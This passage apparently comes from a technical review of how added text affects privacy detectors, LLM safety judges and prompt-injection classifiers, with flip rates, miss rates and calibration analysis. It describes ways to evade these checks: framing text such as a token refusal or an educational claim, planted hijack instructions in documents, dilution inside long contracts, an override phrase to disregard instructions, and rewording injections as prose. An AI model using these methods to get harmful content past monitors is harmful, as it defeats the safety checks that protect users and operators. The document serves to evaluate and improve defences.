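| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.921 | 0.848 | 0.917 | 0.787 | Assigns the wrong type and sometimes returns nothing usable |

Each system was scored only on the types it fully supports, which for spaCy means names and places, so the rows can't be read as a ranking. Presidio found every US social security number and IP address in both the tidy and messy text, because its patterns don't depend on the surrounding words. Qwen also found all of them in the tidy text, but only 92.2% of the social security numbers and 86.3% of the IP addresses in the messy text.

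Zafar and Nowaczyk write that even the best system missed 21.3% of the messy items, and they treat that figure as a risk of exposure. It probably overstates the risk for Qwen, because they also counted an item as missed when Qwen found it but gave it the wrong type. If Qwen listed a card number as a social security number, a program that masks everything on the list would still have removed it. Such errors explain much of the fall in Qwen's recall for card numbers from 1.000 to 0.543. Its recall for places fell from 0.938 to 0.471, partly because it listed cities as part of longer addresses. But Qwen's output was unreadable on 14 messy inputs and an empty list on some casual ones, and those failures would expose all the personal data in the text.

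They also conclude that all three kinds of detector fail on place names. In this experiment, however, Presidio uses spaCy to find names and places, and the two have identical recall for both types, so the evidence comes from two models rather than three. A company running both Presidio and spaCy would gain nothing on names or places, since each misses the same share and presumably the same items.

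These inputs were not written to deceive, and they contain no false claims about the data and no commands. Several of the shifts, such as typing errors, alter the data as well as the words around it. Each set of 80 came from only eight sentence patterns, so one awkward pattern could account for much of a result. The experiment gives a fair idea of how ordinary messiness affects detection, but not of what an adaptive attack could do. Presidio's result on fixed formats is the most likely to hold under attack, because it depends on how the rules work and very little on which sentences the researchers chose.

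### Overall quality on longer documents

Short synthetic examples can flatter a detector. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, published in June, marked up 200 documents by hand, about half of them based on real forms and letters. They separated mandatory items, which a redactor should always remove, from contextual items, which may or may not need removing. Their score is

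The R-Score is a fraction whose numerator is the sum of the covered shares of the mandatory items. Its denominator is the number of mandatory items plus penalties for half-covered contextual items and for redacting harmless text.

Suppose a document has four mandatory items, and a detector covers three completely and half of the fourth. It also covers half of one contextual item, for a penalty of 0.5, and part of one harmless phrase, for a penalty of 1. The score is 3.5 / (4 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.64. Either leaving the contextual item alone or covering all of it would remove the 0.5 penalty and raise the score to 0.70. Excess redaction lowers the score too, so a detector that scores 0.58 does not necessarily miss 42% of the sensitive data.

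Privacy Filter scored 0.58 on the full set, about level with two of the four large models (0.59 and 0.56) despite being a small fraction of their size. GPT-5.4 scored 0.66, and Claude Opus 4.6, working through a file-editing tool, scored highest at 0.71. Privacy Filter's scores varied widely by type of document.

| Documents | Privacy Filter | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
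| Legal | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Medical | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Logs | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Most types have only 15 to 18 documents, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the filter's weakness on logs probably is not. On a subset of 48 documents, the pooled decisions of human volunteers scored 0.77, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, and Privacy Filter scored 0.64.

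In an independent evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the filter on 32 benchmarks and found a similar spread, with an F1 of 0.855 on one synthetic collection and 0.464 on SPY's medical text. The medical score was low mostly because precision was only 0.324, while recall was 0.818. Part of the low precision comes from a difference in definitions. According to OpenAI, SPY counts only information about the person asking the question, so a detector loses precision when it also masks someone else's name.

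The R-Score could stay the same even if added text reversed a detector's decision on every contextual item in the benchmark. The sensitivity of these items depends on their surroundings. In Brynjólfsson and colleagues' example, a set of quarterly figures becomes sensitive when a notice at the top marks it as internal. The volunteers removed 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones, and they disagreed most about the contextual ones. A misleading heading would presumably affect contextual items most, but the score is the same whether a detector removes them or leaves them, as long as it does so cleanly.

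### What added text can change in each design

The three designs give an attacker different things to influence.

| Design | What added text can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Nothing, while the pattern stays intact | The match between a value and its pattern |
| Token labeller | The labels of nearby tokens | The task, the list of categories, or the labels of distant tokens |
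| Generative detector | The instruction followed, the labels chosen, and whether the answer is usable | Only what code outside the model enforces |

Persuasive text doesn't affect pattern rules, but characters placed directly against a value can break a match without changing the value. Presidio, for example, missed phone numbers with an extension attached. A rule that also requires a related word nearby would be more vulnerable, because the attacker can control the nearby words.

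Generative detectors are the most vulnerable. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymising text, reproduces a redaction prompt from Anthropic that tells a model to replace personal data and, if a text contains none, to copy it word for word. An attacker could insert a command that competes with this instruction, or a false claim that there is nothing to replace. The wording of the task also affects results when there is no attack. Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that large models redacted better when asked to edit a file than when asked directly.

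Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running all three designs together and merging their findings. They did not test the combination, and its benefit depends on the attack. A token labeller would not follow a command aimed at a generative detector, so the two should miss fewer of the same items. A false description could affect both, because both use it as evidence. Merging also combines the false positives from all three designs, and Presidio already produces many for dates and Privacy Filter many for code.

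In Dana Holt's record, a token labeller would probably catch her name and perhaps her address, but not the note about the loan and the divorce, which fits none of Privacy Filter's eight categories. Masking her name makes the note less harmful, but a recipient who knows which customer it concerns still learns everything in it. To block the note, the bank would need a detector that judges meaning, such as a generative one, which would be more vulnerable to added text.

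## Safety judges tested with and without added text

The most careful measurements of how added text affects a model that judges meaning come from tests of safety judges, programs that label a language model's reply as safe or unsafe. Researchers use them to score jailbreak experiments, and companies use some of them, known as guard models, to filter replies before users see them. A safety judge looks for harmful content instead of sensitive data, but like a generative detector, it has to decide what a passage means while also reading the text around it.

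*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight judges on the same replies with and without added text. The researchers placed a fixed passage before or after each reply and checked that every byte of the reply had survived in all 2,700 combinations. A changed verdict therefore cannot come from a changed reply. Experiments that use a language model to restyle replies lack this assurance, because the restyling may change a reply's meaning.

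### The replies, the added texts and the judges

The 600 replies came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attempts and the answers they produced. A model had complied with a harmful request in 300 of the replies and refused in the other 300. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, all from 2023 or earlier.

Zhou and colleagues wrote six texts to make the harmful replies look safe: a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics, an imitation of a model's private reasoning, a closing moral warning, a claim that the material was for an educational course, and a token refusal followed by the full harmful answer. They wrote three more to make refusals look dangerous, and none of the nine was a command to the judge.

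Two of the eight judges were GPT-4o-mini with different grading prompts. Three were other general chat models (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5), and one was a keyword rule. The remaining two were guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which was also the main model in the PolicyGuard experiment. Each judge received the harmful request along with the reply.

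### Measuring flips against noise

For harmful replies, Zhou and colleagues define the flip rate as

flip rate = P(judged safe with added text | labelled harmful, judged unsafe without it).

The condition after the bar excludes replies that the judge already got wrong. GPT-4o-mini with the general grading prompt correctly judged 291 of the 300 harmful replies. With the token refusal in front of the replies, it judged 58 of those 291 safe, a flip rate of 19.9%.

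Some verdicts would have changed even without the added text. To measure this noise floor, the researchers had most judges score each original reply three times and counted the share of replies that did not get three identical verdicts, which was 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.8% for DeepSeek. Verdicts varied even though every model ran at temperature zero, the setting at which it should always pick its most likely next word. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, attribute this partly to the servers, which group incoming requests differently from one moment to the next and so run slightly different calculations. These differences matter only when a model scores two answers almost equally, so a high noise floor suggests that many items lie close to the judge's dividing line.

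Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract the noise directly:

excess flip rate = P(flip) − P(disagreement between two identical runs).

Weng and colleagues also run each item three times, but they count the pairs of runs that disagree, while Zhou and colleagues count the items whose three verdicts are not identical. Because each verdict is either safe or unsafe, two of the three pairs disagree on any such item, so Zhou and colleagues' noise floor is 1.5 times as high as Weng and colleagues' measure would be on the same runs. On the lower measure, GPT-4o-mini's noise is about 0.3%, which leaves an excess of 19.6 points over noise. DeepSeek's noise is 3.2% and its highest flip rate was 3.5%, so its flips are hard to tell from noise on either measure.

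A paired test then checks whether the changes lean in one direction. Suppose *b* harmful replies went from unsafe to safe and *c* went from safe to unsafe. If the added text had no directional effect, each change would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

*p* = 2 × Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) / 2^(*b*+*c*), summed from *k* = 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*.

This is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the replies whose verdict changed. For the token refusal on GPT-4o-mini, *b* was 58 and *c* was 2, which gives a *p* of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. For the reflection on ethics, the counts were 14 and 5, and *p* was 0.064. This second result is only suggestive, especially because the researchers tried nine texts on each judge and had to correct for the higher chance of a false positive.

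The flip rate alone can mislead because it leaves out corrections. Without added text, Llama Guard 4 missed 23 of the 300 harmful replies, a miss rate of 7.7%. The educational claim turned 34 correct verdicts into misses and corrected one miss, which raised the miss rate to 18.7%. The closing moral warning had a flip rate of zero and corrected 16 of the 23 misses, which lowered the miss rate to 2.3%.

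### Large differences between judges

The table gives the flip rates, in percent, for the six texts added to harmful replies. The content-only prompt is the second of the two grading prompts for GPT-4o-mini.

| Added text | Adds | Position | GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Tone | Before | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
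| Reflection on ethics | Tone | Before | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Imitation reasoning | Tone | Before | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Moral warning | Tone | After | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Educational claim | Claim | Before | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Token refusal | Claim | Before | 19.9 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 |

The judges had different weaknesses. The educational claim barely affected GPT-4o-mini but had the largest effect on Llama Guard 4. Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 0.4% on the harmful replies, and Qwen-Plus never exceeded 2.7%. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b stayed within its noise floor of 1.5% on all nine texts. This is encouraging for a system like PolicyGuard, but the test used only these fixed texts, which nobody had adapted to the model. Reasoning may explain part of the model's resistance, since it could write up to 4,000 tokens before its verdict, while the chat models had 16 tokens for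 the whole answer.

The keyword judge's results look wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe a rule that labels a reply safe if it contains one of a list of refusal phrases. The token refusal contains such a phrase, so the rule should have labeled every harmful reply that began with it safe, yet they report a flip rate of zero. Perhaps their program contains another rule they do not describe. The keyword judge was only a sanity check, and the discrepancy does not affect the results for the language models.

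Two people also checked 100 of the flips by hand and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. The other ten were all replies that the benchmark had labelled as refusals although they contained usable harmful content. All 44 checked flips on replies labelled harmful were therefore real errors. Only one of the two checkers was independent of the research, and that person reviewed 40 of the 145 items in the full check.

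### Changes of tone and added claims

Text that only changes the tone tests bias more cleanly than text that adds a claim, because it gives the judge no new assertion to weigh. On average, tone-only texts flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Texts that added a claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3%, respectively. These averages include the texts added to refusals.

The difference between claims and tone depends on very few texts, so the figures do not show that claims in general are about three times as effective. On GPT-4o-mini, the three claims other than the token refusal each flipped between 0.8% and 1.9% of verdicts, fewer than the reflection on ethics did. On Llama Guard 4, two claims had large effects and the other two had almost none. It seems more likely that each judge has learned to associate a few kinds of wording with safe replies.

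Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that an added apology could sway safety judges because models usually apologise when they refuse, so apologies and safe replies occur together in judges' training data. They asked 11 judges which was safer, a reply or the same reply with an apology in front. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, and eight others preferred it by 39 to 83 points. Command R preferred the version without it by 49 points, and Command R Plus was close to neutral. When the judges compared replies from two different models, adding an apology to one model's replies shifted its win rate by at most 15 points.

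The educational claim is the text in the experiment most relevant to sensitive data, because an employee might similarly say that a record has a legitimate purpose and that someone has approved it. The text both mentions a course and claims that the exercise is authorised. The token refusal also has two parts, a refusal followed by a statement presenting the answer as hypothetical. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which part of either text had the effect.

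### The privacy category and what carries over

Adding the educational claim flipped Llama Guard 4's verdict on 14 of the 40 privacy replies it had judged correctly (35%), compared with 20 of 237 (8%) in the other nine categories. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the comparison of ten categories. If the 40 replies were independent, the privacy rate could plausibly lie between about 22% and 50%. They are probably not independent, because several attacks on four models would have produced many answers to the same few requests, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

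The category is also less similar to data loss prevention than its name suggests. It contains replies to harmful requests about privacy, and the judge decides whether a reply helps someone do harm, whereas a detector of sensitive data decides whether a record may leave the company. A guard model could easily do badly at one task and well at the other, and the experiment included no customer records to test this.

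Neither GPT-4o-mini nor Llama Guard 4 flipped on any reply about malware or hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges are most reliable when harmful content looks like code and least reliable when it is prose, where a framing sentence blends in. But the evidence is thin, because Llama Guard 4 had only 15 such replies and, at its average flip rate, would have had about a one in seven chance of flipping on none of them.

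The flip rate also depends on which model wrote the replies. The token refusal made GPT-4o-mini change its verdict on 39% of the replies from Vicuna-13B and 26% of those from Llama-2-7B, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Weaker models may write vaguer harmful answers that are closer to borderline for the judge. The 19.9% figure depends on this mix of replies, and a test on current models' replies could give a quite different result.

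### A prompt that asks only about content

The general grading prompt already included instructions to assess content, not tone, and to count a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. GPT-4o-mini still had the 19.9% flip rate with that prompt. Zhou and colleagues then gave the same model a shorter prompt modelled on StrongREJECT, an earlier grading scheme. Its instructions were to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only whether the response contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. The flip rate for the token refusal fell to 1.7%.

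This is strong evidence that the weakness depends on the prompt and is not inherent to the model. It is weaker evidence about which change helped, because the two prompts differ in length, wording and definition of harm. Merely adding a sentence about ignoring tone to a long policy might help little, since the general prompt already contained such a sentence.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, to imitate a system that retrieves documents before answering. The passages changed 24% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, and 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. Telling guards to take the extra context into account, or allowing models more reasoning, helped only marginally. The paper did not subtract a noise floor, but Llama Guard 4's noise in the other experiment was only about 0.3%.

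She and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b, another OpenAI model, changed about 15% of its verdicts when it judged replies, the highest rate of the five guards they tested. They ran it at low reasoning effort. The good result for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b therefore can't be assumed to hold for similar models without testing.

The exact wording of a grading policy can also affect verdicts. Weng and colleagues rewrote policies for judging the actions of AI agents, and three people certified that each rewrite kept the original meaning. On four smaller models, the rewrites still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond noise. For three of those models, the most disruptive change was moving an exception from the middle of a policy to a separate section at the front. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no changes beyond noise. With a smaller detector, the 1.7% may therefore hold only for the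 wording that Zhou and colleagues chose, so an operator would benefit from testing several versions of the same instruction.

The instruction to ignore framing would also cause more false positives in data loss prevention than in safety judging. A harmful recipe remains harmful whatever the introduction says, but a detector of sensitive data that ignored framing would block records truthfully labelled as test data, as PolicyGuard's rule does for test credentials. A company would have to measure the false positives on customer records and business documents before adopting the same approach.

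### Repeated scoring and panels of judges

Asking the same judge again did little to correct the errors. Zhou and colleagues scored each reply containing the token refusal three times and took the majority verdict. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 19.9% to 18.2%. In 14.4% of cases, all three verdicts were wrong.

Majority voting removes most occasional errors but not consistent ones. If a judge wrongly passes an item with probability *q* on each run, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which is 0.028 at *q* = 0.1 but 0.972 at *q* = 0.9, slightly worse than a single run. The added text produced mostly consistent errors. It also pushed some replies close to the dividing line between safe and unsafe, since GPT-4o-mini's verdicts varied between runs on 10.0% of replies with the token refusal, compared with 0.5% of the originals. Llama Guard 4's verdicts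 barely varied. With the educational claim, its flip rate was 12.3% on a single scoring, and 11.9% flipped on all three.

One added text can weaken two judges at once, though using different judges seems more promising because their weaknesses differ. The token refusal raised GPT-4o-mini's miss rate from 3.0% to 21.7% and Llama Guard 4's from 7.7% to 15.3%. If their misses were independent, the share of harmful replies that both missed would rise from 0.2% to 3.3%, about 14 times as many. If they tended to miss the same replies, the share with the added text could be as high as 15.3%. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many replies both judges missed.

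The best panel that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested had three models, which they chose partly for opposite biases so that one model's preference would cancel another's. It was much less sensitive to added text than most single judges, though apologies still affected it. An operator can only choose such a panel after measuring each model's bias, and the three models might share a bias on a different kind of wording that an employee found.

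### Text before and after the reply

The table can't show whether prefixes are more dangerous than suffixes, because Zhou and colleagues did not try any text in both positions. Seven of their nine texts came before the reply, including all four that added a claim. The two that came after it were a moral warning and a lecture about danger. The only suffix for harmful replies caused no harmful flips on any judge, but this could be due to its content rather than its position.

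The moral warning may have failed because of its content. It described the preceding material as dangerous, which gives a judge a reason to call the reply unsafe wherever the warning is placed. Consistent with this, the warning changed seven of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 16 of Llama Guard 4's from safe to unsafe, and none from unsafe to safe.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment has the same limitation. A friendly closing offer of further help had much less effect than the opening apology, with net preferences ranging from 17 points against it to 10 points for it. The apology and the offer differ in wording as well as position, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

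A suffix can greatly raise a judge's miss rate. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) placed a long passage resembling a refusal after each of 100 replies, half of them harmful. The guard model WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful replies without the passage and all of them with it. For a judge trained by the developers of HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, the miss rate rose from 12% to 24%, and to 94% when the researchers extended the passage to at least 8,000 characters. The miss rate of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, fell from 50% to 28%.

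In another condition, they kept what appears to be the same closing passage and added another refusal before the reply. They do not compare the two conditions, but doing so shows what a prefix adds when a suffix is already there.

| Judge | Miss rate, no added text | Suffix only | Suffix and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 8% | 28% |
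| WildGuard | 2% | 100% | 100% |

The prefix made two judges much worse and one better, while WildGuard already had the worst possible rate without it. Each rate comes from only 50 harmful replies, the prefix also made the input longer, and there was no condition with the prefix alone. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a rule that only one side of the text matters.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of position. It places the decisive phrase of a harmful prompt at the beginning, middle or end of the same harmless filler. Several guards that read from left to right became much less accurate when the phrase came first and a lot of filler followed. These guards produce their verdict after the last word, and apparently give less weight to evidence far back in the text. Lek and colleagues report the results as curves without exact rates,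 and use them to argue for their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, whose accuracy changed little with position. In these tests, which used prompts rather than replies, neutral text reduced accuracy more when it came after the harmful part than when it came before, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

The request can also affect a judge's verdict on the reply. In 250 pairs, Lek and colleagues attached the same safe reply to a safe request and then to an unsafe one. With the unsafe request, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. For ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate input formats for judging requests and replies, it changed by less than half a point. Lek and colleagues did not test the more worrying case, in which a harmless-looking request makes a harmful reply seem safe. At Dana Holt's bank, an output detector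 that reads the employee's request along with the answer would give the employee another place to put misleading text, even if the model repeated none of it.

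## Injection detectors tested on instructions inside ordinary documents

Many systems add an injection detector, which looks for manipulation rather than sensitive data or harmful content. Google, for example, runs such classifiers in front of Gemini. With a reliable injection detector, Dana Holt's bank could stop misleading text before it reached the main model or the data detector. Most injection detectors are small classifiers that, like Privacy Filter, cannot carry out commands.

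### What the classifiers learn and what their scores mean

Protect AI trained ProtectAI-v2, a widely used detector, on public collections of prompts and on injections the company wrote itself, each labelled as benign or as an injection. According to the company's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector correctly labelled 95.25% of 20,000 prompts from collections outside its training data.

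Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, is meant to detect a narrower category of prompts, those that explicitly attempt to override earlier instructions. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* classes these prompts as malicious whether or not they are harmful. Meta dropped an older label for text that might lead a model to follow unintended instructions because it found that category too broad to be useful.

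Both detectors compute one number for attack, *z*ₐ, and one for benign text, *z*ᵦ, and convert them to a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = exp(*z*ₐ) / (exp(*z*ₐ) + exp(*z*ᵦ)).

The detector's score reflects how much more the text resembles the attacks in the training data than the benign examples. It is a reliable probability of attack only if the detector's real input resembles the training data, including in the proportion of attacks. The score also does not measure sensitivity, so Dana Holt's record with no added text should score near zero even though the bank must not release it.

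### Thresholds carried over to new attacks

In *Confidently Wrong*, published in June 2026, Md Anas Biswas tested ProtectAI-v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it blocked 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text. This change in the kind of text is the "attack shift". The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one.

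The documents came from BIPIA, a Microsoft benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. Biswas used 778 clean emails and tables, 60 documents with planted scams or misinformation, and 150 with "hijacks". A hijack is an instruction, such as a request to translate the output, that changes how a model answers without adding harmful content.

| Test | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
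|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmful text in documents missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Hijacks in documents missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Clean documents blocked | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

ProtectAI-v2's good result on jailbreaks deserves little weight, because Protect AI lists the jailbreak collection Biswas used among the model's training data. The injections that the detectors missed in documents often worked. When Biswas gave the injected documents to two small open models with no other defence, 41% of the injections succeeded on one and 43% on the other. Those that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed succeeded about as often as those they had caught.

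The miss rates may not apply to other attacks because all the documents came from one benchmark, the instruction was always at the end, and the median input was only 19 tokens long. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors with thresholds set to block 1% of harmless inputs. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 10.4% of BIPIA's injections but 69.4% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands to the model, which Meta trained the detector to find. ProtectAI-v2 caught less than 1% of the injections in each benchmark.

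Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs with the same form as their training inputs. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, and it caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. A bank would learn little from a detector's benchmark score unless the benchmark resembled the bank's own emails and records.

### Harmful wording and coherent surroundings

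To find out why the detectors missed injections in documents, Biswas separately varied whether an instruction had harmful wording and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
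| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

ProtectAI-v2's average score over several instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070. The lower average is still above the detector's threshold of 0.028, so the fall alone does not show how many instructions the detector would miss.

Any added text might have lowered the score simply by making the input longer. To test this, Biswas surrounded the harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding, so length alone cannot explain the difference. But the two fillers also differed in vocabulary and subject, and the padding itself may have raised the score. Shuffling the words of the coherent document would have been a better test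 of coherence. Biswas had not planned these experiments in advance and describes them as exploratory.

Biswas instead attributes Prompt Guard 2's misses to a reliance on harmful content. The larger version scored harmfully worded instructions higher than harmless ones, and its scores changed little when the instructions were moved into a document. This explanation fits poorly with Meta's definition, which disregards harm. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), of the contract-review company Ivo AI, scored 504 sentences that varied an instruction's wording but kept its purpose fixed. Adding a stock command to disregard earlier instructions raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's average score by 0.900, from 0.038. The detector therefore seems to respond to familiar attack phrases, which may be more common in harmful instructions.

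### Dilution in longer documents

A detector can miss an embedded instruction because it would not recognise the instruction even on its own, or because of dilution, where the surrounding text lowers a score that would otherwise have been high enough. Heimann and colleagues distinguished the two by scoring each planted text alone and then inside 60 contracts, using a threshold of 0.5.

Surrounding text severely diluted detection by an older Protect AI detector, which recognised three of four blunt commands alone but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. A detector from Horizon Labs, trained on injections in documents, recognised all four and flagged them in 99% of the contracts it had passed when clean, although it also flagged 38% of those contracts when they contained only a harmless insertion. The larger Prompt Guard 2 recognised none of the five instructions written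 as contract clauses, even alone, so removing the surrounding contract would not have helped.

For ProtectAI-v2, the choice of contract explained 89.9% of the variation in scores in one collection and 97.6% in another, while the choice of inserted text explained less than half a percent. The surrounding document can evidently raise or lower the score, which helps to reconcile two of Biswas's results. Coherent text lowered ProtectAI-v2's score in one experiment, yet the detector blocked 39.7% of clean documents in another.

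A common remedy for dilution is to divide a document into windows, score each one, and use the highest score. Meta recommends scanning long inputs in segments because Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector for web pages used overlapping windows of that size and kept false positives close to 1%, with its threshold chosen in advance. Dividing the text would probably not have prevented the drop Biswas measured, because 600 characters of English fit easily within one such window.

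More windows also mean more chances of a false positive. If each harmless window has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a harmless document of *n* windows has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of at least one false positive. That is 1.3% for the median contract in either of Heimann and colleagues' collections, which has 13 windows, and 30% for their longest, which has 358. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a detector with a sliding window. With the threshold low enough to catch every attack, the detector's false positive rate rose from 0.2% on 20-word documents to 29.6% on 2,000-word documents. A bank that checks both short messages and long files may need a different threshold for each.

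### A polite sentence beside a customer record

If the bank's employee adds a polite sentence to Dana Holt's record saying that she has agreed to the transfer, an injection detector would probably not flag it, because the sentence contains no command and reads like ordinary business prose.

The closest evidence comes from Heimann and colleagues, who put three claims into contracts: two that lawyers had already settled the matter under review, and one that the relevant terms were in another document. Two of the eleven detectors flagged every clean contract, so their results can't be used to judge whether they detect the claims. Of the other nine, only the first Prompt Guard scored any claim above 0.5 when tested on the claim alone, and it flagged that claim in just 2% of contracts, as often as it flagged harmless clauses. Similarly, filters did little better than guessing on Abdelnabi and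 Bagdasarian's paired emails.

Commands are easier for these detectors to find. In another experiment, Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and added a command telling a model judge to pass them. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, missed 80.9% of the inputs with the command, up from 70.8% without it. The injection detectors missed fewer, because the command made the inputs look more like known attacks. ProtectAI-v2's miss rate fell from 68.1% to 18.6%, and the larger Prompt Guard 2's fell from 55.7% to 4.3%. An injection detector could therefore protect a generative data detector from crude commands while doing little against false claims. The protection against commands is also limited. Automatically rewording injections as ordinary prose raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 59.3% to 98.9%, though it also made the injections less effective.

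None of these experiments shows that the courteous sentence would fool the data detector or the main model. ProtectAI-v2's score for an injection fell when the injection was in coherent text, but a data detector's score for an account number might not. A true description of the data raised the recall of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. It seems safe to infer that the bank should never use a low injection score as a reason to skip the data check.

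Prompted language models did better on the contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the clean contracts and scored every contract with a planted instruction above its clean original. Opus and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 also caught some of the false claims. But Heimann and colleagues wrote the detection prompt with such contracts in mind, so the results may not hold for a bank's emails.

### Calibration and the confidence of misses

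A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often attacks occur. For example, about 20% of the inputs it scores at 0.2 should be attacks. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts inputs into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of attacks, giving larger bins more weight. When attacks are rare, harmless inputs dominate this average, so it can be low even if the detector scores attacks badly.

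Biswas's severity-aware approach therefore uses only attacks. Severity is the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, those whose detector score *p* falls below a threshold *t*. A severity near 1 means that the detector scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. A companion measure averages 1 − *p* over all attacks, caught or missed.

An invented set of 1,000 documents contains four attacks, which score 0.90, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00, and 996 harmless documents, which all score 0.00. At a threshold of 0.028, the detector misses three attacks, and the severity is (0.98 + 0.99 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.99. The error over all four attacks is 0.77. Yet the ordinary calibration error looks excellent, at about 0.003.

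In the experiments, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it, while miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Severity varied so little largely because of how it is defined. A missed attack must score below *t*, so severity always exceeds 1 − *t*, which is 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, mostly well below the thresholds. A rule that sends borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of them.

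The claim of miscalibration is weaker. On harmful text in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an ordinary error of 0.062 and an error of 0.907 on attacks alone, which Biswas takes as evidence of severe miscalibration. But attacks made up only 60 of the 838 documents, or 7.2%. A detector that gave every document a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on that set, and its error on attacks alone would be 0.928. The 0.907 error shows that the detector gave most attacks low scores and so detects them poorly, but it doesn't prove that the detector is miscalibrated.

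Severity improves how researchers report misses. Biswas used it only to describe the detectors' scores and retrained none of them, so the detectors did not improve.

### Why a new threshold cannot repair the score

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents. If the scores were unrelated to whether a document contains an attack, a threshold that blocks 40% of harmless documents would also block 40% of attacks and miss the other 60%. The miss rate and false positive rate would therefore add up to 100% at any threshold, and a useful detector needs a much lower total. The table gives this total for hijacks in documents at each detector's original threshold and, for two detectors, also at a threshold reset to block 1% of the clean documents.

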